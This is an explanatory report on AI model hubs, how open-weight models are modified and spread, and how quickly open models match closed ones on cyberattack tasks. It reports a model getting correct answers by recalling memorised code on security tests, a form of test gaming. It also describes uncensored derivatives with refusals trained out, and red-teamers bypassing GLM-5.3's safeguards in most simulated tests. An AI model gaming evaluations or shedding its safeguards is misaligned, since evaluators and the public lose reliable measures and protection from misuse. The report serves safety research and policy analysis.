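# Do model hubs help or hurt AI safety practice?

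## What a model hub is and how hubs became central

A model hub is a website that stores, indexes and serves trained AI models from many different publishers. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and usually anyone can download one, even without an account. Hubs do for AI models roughly what GitHub does for source code. Researchers, companies and hobbyists look there first when they need a model, and most publish there when they have made one. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which began as a start-up in New York. Safety researchers use hubs to find models whose internals they can study, and other people use the same hubs to find models that will not refuse requests. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether hubs help their work more than they harm it.

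### Weights, and who can get them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with enormous quantities of real text or images and adjusts each weight to give a closer match. The code that does the arithmetic is short and usually public, but the weights can cost millions of dollars in computing time to produce. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

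A model's size limits who can use it. A model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes and needs a good graphics card. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, with some loss of quality. The biggest models on hubs have around a trillion weights. They are free to download, but few individuals own a machine that could run them.

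An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama models and most of Alibaba's Qwen models belong here. A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well; the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, are among the best known. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or of a licensed host, and users send it requests. (Companies often write "open source" when they mean only that the weights are available.)

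The difference matters for safety because it determines who controls the model after release. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban accounts and withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded a copy. The copy keeps only the safeguards trained into it, mainly refusal of harmful requests, and the downloader can train those out. But open weights let scientists record the model's internal activity, retrain it under controlled conditions, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. If the model is fully open, they can also examine its training data.

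### One model's passage through a hub

Meta created a repository on Hugging Face for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it released in July 2024. A repository is a folder with a public page. This one holds the weights, a small configuration file that describes the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, the table for turning text into numbers. Hugging Face repositories run on Git, the version-tracking system that programmers use for code. Git records every change, so a researcher can retrieve the exact version behind an earlier result.

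Hugging Face checks files as they are uploaded. According to Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, it runs an antivirus program on every file, uses another scanner to look for passwords and keys uploaded by accident, and includes scans from two outside security firms, Protect AI and JFrog. It also inspects files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, because a pickle file can contain instructions that run on the user's computer as soon as it loads. These checks protect the downloader's machine or the uploader's secrets, but they don't cover what the model will write once it is running.

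A visitor to the page sees the model card, which describes the model's purpose, training, limits and test results. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 is long and includes benchmark scores and an account of safety testing. The card's file begins with a block of labels in a fixed format (licence, languages and any parent model), which the hub's search filters use. Hugging Face offers a template, but many publishers leave the card nearly empty.

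The publisher then chooses a licence. Meta wrote its own, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and everyone to follow an acceptable use policy. Meta also turned on gating, an optional setting that requires users to accept terms or get approval before downloading. To download Llama 3.1, users had to log in, give their name, date of birth, country and employer, agree to the licence and wait for approval. But gating covers only one repository, and other accounts republished the same weights without the form.

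Downloading a model takes one line of code that names the repository. The software saves the files to disk, and from then on the model runs without a connection to Hugging Face or Meta. If Meta later deleted the repository, every downloaded copy would still work.

People who do not want to install anything can use a Space, a page on Hugging Face where they can use a model through their browser while it runs on servers that Hugging Face controls. Hugging Face can stop the use of a model there by taking the page down, much as the developer of a closed model can cut off access, but it cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

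Users then publish modified versions of the model, called derived models. A popular model can have thousands of them. Users might fine-tune Llama, which means training it further on new data, to help with medical notes or write fan fiction. Some merge two fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights. Redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's models, quantize it into half a dozen sizes for different computers. Some users alter it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and publish the result, often with "uncensored" in the name. Each derived model has its own repository and card, and the link back to Meta's original depends largely on whether the uploader fills in the right label.

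### From university servers to Hugging Face

Researchers shared models long before hubs existed. In the early and middle 2010s, a group with a new image-recognition network would typically put its code on GitHub and its weights on a university server, where the link might break once the student maintaining it left. The Caffe Model Zoo, which a Berkeley group started in 2014, was mostly a list of such links for users of Caffe, a framework (a software library for building and training networks). Google's TensorFlow Hub (2018) and Facebook's PyTorch Hub (2019) let users load a model with one command, each for its own framework. Digregorio and colleagues explain that PyTorch Hub leaves the models on GitHub, where a short script in each repository specifies how PyTorch fetches and starts them.

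Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers. In late 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that researchers were eager to try, but its code worked only with TensorFlow. Within weeks Hugging Face published a version for PyTorch, the rival framework. That code grew into a library called Transformers, which could load models from many laboratories with the same few commands. When a user typed a model's name, the library downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's storage.

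Over the next two years the company let anyone upload to that storage. The technical change was modest, but it probably did more than anything else to make the hub central. Anyone who already had the library could now load a model from an unknown student the same way they loaded one from Google. Publishers uploaded their models there to reach those users, and each new upload gave users another reason to stay.

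Image generators brought model hubs their first mass audience. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had developed with the start-up Runway and university researchers in Munich. It ran on a gaming graphics card, and within months hobbyists were fine-tuning it on particular art styles, fictional characters and real people. Civitai, a hub devoted to such models, opened that November. Much of what it hosted was soon small add-on files, which change a base model's output without containing the model itself and so were easy to make and share.

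Language models followed in 2023. In February Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody leaked the weights as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers rather than from a hub. In July Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, and Hugging Face was one of the places to get it. In September the French company Mistral announced its first model with only a torrent link, but it also put the weights on Hugging Face. By 2025 Chinese developers, especially Alibaba and DeepSeek, were publishing many of the strongest open-weight models on Hugging Face.

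### The main hubs and their size

The main hubs overlap, but they carry different things and serve different people.

| Hub | Who runs it | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | Models of every type, datasets, and Spaces |
| ModelScope | Alibaba | A similar range, mainly for users in China |
| Civitai | An independent US company | Image and video models, mostly derived ones, with galleries of their output |
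| Ollama | The company behind a program of the same name for running models at home | Language models, mostly quantized and ready to run |
| Kaggle | Google | Models beside the datasets and notebooks of a data-science competition site |

Some of these differences directly affect safety. ModelScope matters because users in mainland China have been unable to reach Hugging Face by ordinary means since 2023, so a model that Hugging Face removes may still be easy to find on a site governed by another country's law. Kaggle absorbed all of TensorFlow Hub in 2023. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for models contributed by Kaggle users. Kaggle relies mainly on running these models in its own isolated cloud notebooks, which doesn't protect people who download a model and run it elsewhere.

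The latest figures for Hugging Face come from Nvidia, the chipmaker that plans to buy it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced the purchase on 3 September 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) lists more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and says more than 200,000 companies use the platform. Digregorio and colleagues put the number of models at over 2.1 million in 2025, so it has grown by about 40% since. These totals count repositories, and a model repository may hold a quantized copy of a famous model, a student's homework or an abandoned test. A small fraction of the models draws most of the downloads.

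### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed to pay $12,930,300,000 for Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, breaks this down into about $11.9 billion in cash for stockholders and up to $1.0 billion in shares to keep employees from leaving. Nvidia sells most of the chips on which people train and run AI models. It is also, by its own account, the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. As owner, it could favour its own hardware or models. Huang promised that developers will not need Nvidia chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy from it, and that the site will continue to support other makers' chips, rival clouds and models "from every model builder".

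The purchase had not closed by 17 November 2026, when Nvidia's quarterly filing still described an agreement to acquire, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. On 28 October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the hub to hurt rivals. Two weeks later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over for the time being.

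Huang's departure does not cancel the promises, since the September filing also commits Nvidia to keeping the platform open. But the announcement doesn't say how long they last or who could enforce them, and they are about competition. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, without saying how. He made no commitment about which models the hub will remove, what it will require on a model card, or whether it will change the terms for gating. A new owner could tighten or loosen any of those rules without breaking a promise in the post.

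### Safety practice, and three separate effects

Whether hubs help or hurt depends on what counts as safety practice. In this report, it means research on making models safe, testing them, documenting and releasing them carefully, and preventing their misuse. A hub can help with one of these and hurt another. For example, easy downloads let a doctoral student study how a model represents deception, but they also let a fraudster run the model unmonitored.

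Whether model hubs help or hurt safety practice also depends on which effects one attributes to the hub. To isolate the effect of publishing weights, one would compare an open model with a closed model of the same ability. For the effect of hosting them on a hub, the comparison is with the same weights on the developer's own website or in a torrent. For the effect of the hub's rules on removal, gating and documentation, it is with the same hub under different rules. The uncensored copies of Llama illustrate all three effects. They can exist because Meta published the weights. People can find them in seconds, with a description and a choice of sizes, because a hub indexes them. The hub's moderators partly determine how long they stay available there.

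People easily confuse these effects, partly because so much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which displays download counts and parent labels for its models. Nobody has comparable figures for torrents or private copies. A count of harmful models on Hugging Face does not by itself show that they would have been rarer, or harder to get, without the hub.

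## How models spread and change on a hub

Two studies use Hugging Face's download counts and parent labels to measure how models spread. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the ancestry of 1.86 million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks 2.2 billion downloads over five years. Both studies found that models keep changing after release. People mostly fine-tune a model, merge it with another or quantize it before uploading the new version.

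### Fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which produces a file as large as the original. Many hobbyists use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. One layer of an 8-billion-weight model might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original table. The publisher can upload only the correction, often a file under 100 megabytes, and the user's software downloads the base model separately and adds the two together.

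Merging combines models without any training. If one weight is 0.56 in a version fine-tuned for French and 0.48 in a version fine-tuned for coding, an equal merge sets it to the average, 0.52, and does the same for the billions of other weights. This works best when both versions come from the same base model, because otherwise weights in the same position may have different functions. The merged model often has some of both skills, and a home computer can produce it. According to *Model Merging* (2026), roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, are merges. People seem to make merges more than they use them, though. Longpre and colleagues found that merges accounted for 1.3% of 2025 downloads among the most downloaded models.

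Quantization rounds the weights. The software takes a small block of them, perhaps 32, and divides the range they cover into steps. Four bits allow sixteen steps. If the steps are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. The file then stores only a number from 0 to 15 for each weight and the step size for each block. Rounding makes every weight slightly wrong, but a four-bit language model usually keeps most of its ability.

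This rounding largely determines who can run a model. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that gives:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | Someone with a 24 GB graphics card, or a rented server |
| 8 | 8 GB | Someone with a mid-range gaming computer |
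| 4 | 4 GB | Someone with an ordinary 16 GB laptop, though slowly |

The actual memory requirements are a little higher. The step sizes add about half a bit per weight, which turns 4 GB into 4.5 GB. The software also needs memory for the conversation so far, about 1 GB for 6,000 words with Llama 3.1 8B, so the 16-bit version does not fit on a 16 GB card.

Models of this size are the most downloaded language models on the hub. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models and found that those with 7 to 9 billion weights drew 33.8% of the downloads. All models under 10 billion weights, including these, drew about 75%. Quantization helps much less to spread the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so even at four bits per weight it needs about 336 GB.

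Developers leave most of the quantizing to other people. Many programs for running models at home read a file format called GGUF. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report.

### Rebuilding the family trees

Someone who uploads a model derived from another can name the parent model in the labels at the top of the model card. The labels also give the type of change, so Hugging Face can tell a fine-tuned Llama from a quantized one. Laufer and colleagues collected these labels for every public model through the hub's programming interface and linked each parent to its children to form a large set of family trees.

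The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, contained 147 models. IBM's original had eighteen children, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children, yet the tree spanned five generations. Quantized copies usually have no children because people prefer to start further training from the unrounded weights.

The researchers counted 191,072 fine-tuning links across the hub. In 40,922 of them, or roughly one in five, the parent model was itself fine-tuned from another model. Most large family trees are broad and shallow, but a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

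Laufer and colleagues compared the labels on parent and child models. The task changed in 23% of parent-child pairs and the licence in 15%. The list of supported languages tended to shrink, often to English alone. Members of one family resembled each other much more than random pairs of models did. But two children of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite, because each child is one step from its parent and two steps from its sibling, so people must be changing models in similar directions. Shared tools probably explain some of this, since a popular fine-tuning program fills in the same labels for everyone who uses it.

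These comparisons concern labels and model cards. The researchers did not run the models, so the trees cannot show whether a model kept its parent's safeguards. A copy that no longer refused harmful requests, but kept its parent's task, language and licence, would still look like a close relative.

The trees probably also leave out some connections between models, because they include only the links that uploaders declared and often count different sizes of one release as separate base models. For example, the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 belong to different families even though one team made both.

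### Where the downloads go

A family tree of models gives a popular model and an abandoned experiment the same weight. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records to see which models people downloaded between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

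The closer analysis covered the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models appeared in more than one week, this came to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the hub, which together drew 49.6% of all downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) later attributed that share to 200 models and seems to have misread the method, though downloads are still very concentrated when spread across 2,875.

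For each of the 2,875 models, the researchers took the type of publisher from Hugging Face's website, and trained annotators recorded how the model had been made. The shares below are shares of downloads.

| | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Published by unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
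| Fine-tuned by a cheap method such as LoRA | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantized | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads, mostly of small models that classify text and images or turn them into numbers for search. Stable Diffusion then gave hobbyists a model they wanted to modify, and the three companies' share fell steeply. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, this time among Chinese developers. Among models published in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American organisations for 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for about 14%.

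The Chinese lead has since grown, at least for language models. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. They also found that Qwen was the base for 1% of new derived models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Their count leaves out GGUF copies and models with five or fewer downloads, so mass-produced conversions do not explain Qwen's rise.

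Redistributors have become as important as some developers. Three of them (LM Studio's community account, Comfy and MLX Community) drew over 22% of downloads of models from the year to August 2025. LM Studio's account alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer. Each download is counted under the account that published the file, so downloads of a Qwen model repackaged by LM Studio's account count towards LM Studio's share.

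Over the whole period, about two in five downloads among the 2,875 models went to models derived from others: 21% to fine-tuned models, 16% to models that had continued their original style of training on more data, and 4% to quantized models. Models at least two steps removed from their origin received 7% of downloads. But the definition of a derived model covers any model that starts from another's weights, including a chat version that a company makes from its own base model, so the total is not the share of downloads that went to models altered by outsiders.

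### Limits of download counts

A download is a request for a file, often made automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site picks a file to track in each repository, usually the configuration file, and adds a download whenever software requests it, even if only to check the file's details. Hugging Face states elsewhere in its documentation that the public figures are "not deduplicated by user", so a programmer who restarts the same script thirty times can add thirty downloads.

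Automated systems can dominate download counts. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that search software uses to compare sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for the entire hub over five years, after removing repeats. They cite vLLM, a program for serving language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. To limit such effects, they rank countries and developers using only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

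Ranking models by likes, which require a deliberate click, gives a rather different order from ranking them by downloads. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures for 66,909 models and found a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. Quantized models made up 31.1% of the less-liked group and 14.7% of the most-liked group, but their share varied little with downloads. People apparently download them as a convenient form of a model they already know.

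Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud providers keep their own copies and that people in China may use ModelScope. Nobody counts the files that users pass to one another. The 2026 revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* adds that the records omit models that had been deleted or made private by the time of collection. This is a serious gap for safety research, because harmful models are presumably among the most likely to disappear.

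Estimates can differ widely depending on the method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard that accompanies the Longpre data and found that Chinese models took over 45% of 2025 downloads of recent models, rather than 17.1%. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and the dashboard uses public counts, which include repeat downloads. The number of derived models is also uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000, while Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448.

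The broad trends are more reliable than the percentages. In the revised paper, the researchers repeated the analysis with a six-month limit on a model's age and with no limit. Both times, concentration fell in the early years and rose again in 2025. The data don't show what anyone did with a model after downloading it.

### What concentration means for safety

A derived model starts with its parent's weights, so it may keep what the parent learned, including when to refuse a request, if later training does not disturb it. A developer who does careful safety work on a popular base model can therefore improve thousands of models derived from it, including many whose makers never thought about safety. Most new derived language models now start from Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba's decisions about refusals probably affect more of them than any other developer's. A bias or hidden vulnerability in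 Qwen would spread the same way.

Corrections spread much less easily. If Alibaba repaired a flaw and published new weights, the full-size derived models already on the hub would keep the old ones. Each publisher would have to repeat the fine-tuning or conversion, and a hobbyist who made a model two years ago may have no interest in doing so. The Qwen team published about 0.2% of the GGUF copies of its models, so it could replace very few of them itself. The concentration among redistributors makes corrections somewhat easier to spread, because a handful of accounts could replace the copies that many people use, but a careless or malicious change by one of those accounts would also reach many users.

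Modifying a model can also remove a safeguard, sometimes by accident. Other people can then fine-tune, merge or quantize the altered copy, and their versions start without the safeguard.

People could share and modify published weights even without a hub. But the hub's parent labels let a researcher who discovers a flaw in a base model list its declared descendants within minutes, which would not be possible for copies shared as torrents. The list would be more complete if Hugging Face required uploaders to name the parent model.

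## How soon dangerous capabilities reach open models

Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, that capability stays available because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Closed models have usually acquired such capabilities first, so anyone preparing for them needs to know how long open-weight models take to catch up. This delay, called the capability lag, is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it.

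Researchers have measured the lag best for cyberattacks because they can safely let a model attack a computer network built with deliberate flaws and check automatically whether the attack worked.

### How researchers calculate the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to give both the same tasks, find the first closed model that did about as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. For example, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, in February. If the two solve about the same share of the tasks, and no earlier closed model did, GLM-5.2 is four months behind.

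Some evaluators pool many tests instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points stronger would have odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Evaluators find the lag by looking up when closed models first reached the open model's score. Pooling makes the estimate depend less on any one test, though the choice of tests still affects it.

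A lag in months does not measure how far apart the models are. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in March and a new one scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 50 in July has a lag of four months but is 30 points below the best closed model. The lag also does not predict when an open model will reach 80.

### The UK institute's study

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two candidates for the most capable open-weight model.

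They began with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These matches are least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks and probably worries defenders most. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

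The researchers also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long task.

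The two results for GLM-5.2 give AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The new range does not quite fit DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyberattacks, so V4-Pro's lag there must be longer than seven months. But the leading open model's lag matters most to defenders, because a skill becomes available to everyone as soon as one open model has it.

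The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might partly make up for its weaker performance. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

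The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended company because it had no staff fighting back, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and it treats results from the networks as weaker evidence. But the researchers did not tune their set-up to get the most out of the open models, so they probably slightly underestimated what those models can do.

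AISI did not predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill the institute had recorded. Z.ai launched a much stronger model the month after the study.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

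Anthropic published its own tests of the model on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could, by itself, build sophisticated exploits, which are programs that turn flaws into working attacks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

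*Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by Vonk (2026), discusses tests in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero. In a less formal session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown bugs and built a working attack from them. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

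Fasano and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Vonk explains that two of the three techniques need a kind of access that Claude's customers don't have. The difference in results is therefore due at least as much to open versus closed release as to any difference in how the companies trained their models to refuse.

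Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of Chinese AI. In its assessment of 17 September, which Vonk quotes, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 100% for the best US result, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, against 44.4%.

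CAISI's figures look very different from Anthropic's partly because the two count differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress. ExploitBench has 16 checkpoints, which run from making the program crash to taking full control of it. Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits. Even without partial credit, a 12.2% chance of success per attempt would mean a 32% chance of at least one success in three, if the attempts were independent.

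CAISI and Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. CAISI used the best US models it had tested by September, and Anthropic used its own Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April, just over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. So "nearly as good as Mythos Preview" and "about four months behind" mean roughly the same thing.

Both evaluators tested the US models with safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public cannot use those versions. GLM-5.3 may have been the most capable model available to someone whom neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would approve for access.

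Other evaluators found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined several cyber tests into an index. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches, on that index, the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

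| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree on the rough size of the lag, but each evaluator used its own tests, so the estimates don't show whether the lag shrank between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

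Irregular also found a weakness that affects many such tests. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, and GLM-5.3 could often recall the original code, which helped it identify the changes. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model would get no such help with private or newly written software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the lag much.

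Tests of newer open models suggest that how models rank depends on the type of attack. BB Arena, whose makers also sell training exercises for AI security, tests models on 100 private web security exercises that they cannot have seen in training. In the 25 November 2026 ranking on its page *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 22, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 12. A model that refuses an exercise cannot solve it, so the scores reflect willingness as well as skill. Still, the one-point difference between Claude Opus 5, a closed model, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a reason not to assume that open models lag by the same amount of time in every kind of hacking.

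### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Benchmarks mostly use old software flaws, but Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that people were about to install. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, studying the correction can reveal the flaw.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report giving GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the fastest in 12 hours. A user could have lost files from their computer just by visiting a prepared web page. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 before any of these versions came out, so the model could hardly have memorised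 the fixes, which answers part of the worry about benchmarks.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost of an attack at roughly $1,000 per release, but this leaves out the preparation. The research team had first spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including failed experiments and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but attacking each new version would then be cheap.

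The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release, so similar attacks should now be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the team spent about another $100,000. The result therefore applies to one browser over six weeks, and Ament and colleagues do not claim to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

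When an open-weight model runs on another company's servers, that company has a chance to notice misuse. None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

### Real attacks

A model that can break into a test network gives criminals an opportunity, but they still have to choose a target, get past its defences and profit from the attack. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. He also said that many AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill.

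In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence that attackers have used AI, but they may not have used an open-weight model. An agent is a program that gives a model tools and instructions, and an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model.

Nathan Lambert has made the strongest case that the danger was exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he recalls arguing, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that "there's little public evidence that much has changed". Some people had warned in April that a model like Mythos Preview would cause a disaster in the wrong hands, but Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached that level without causing one.

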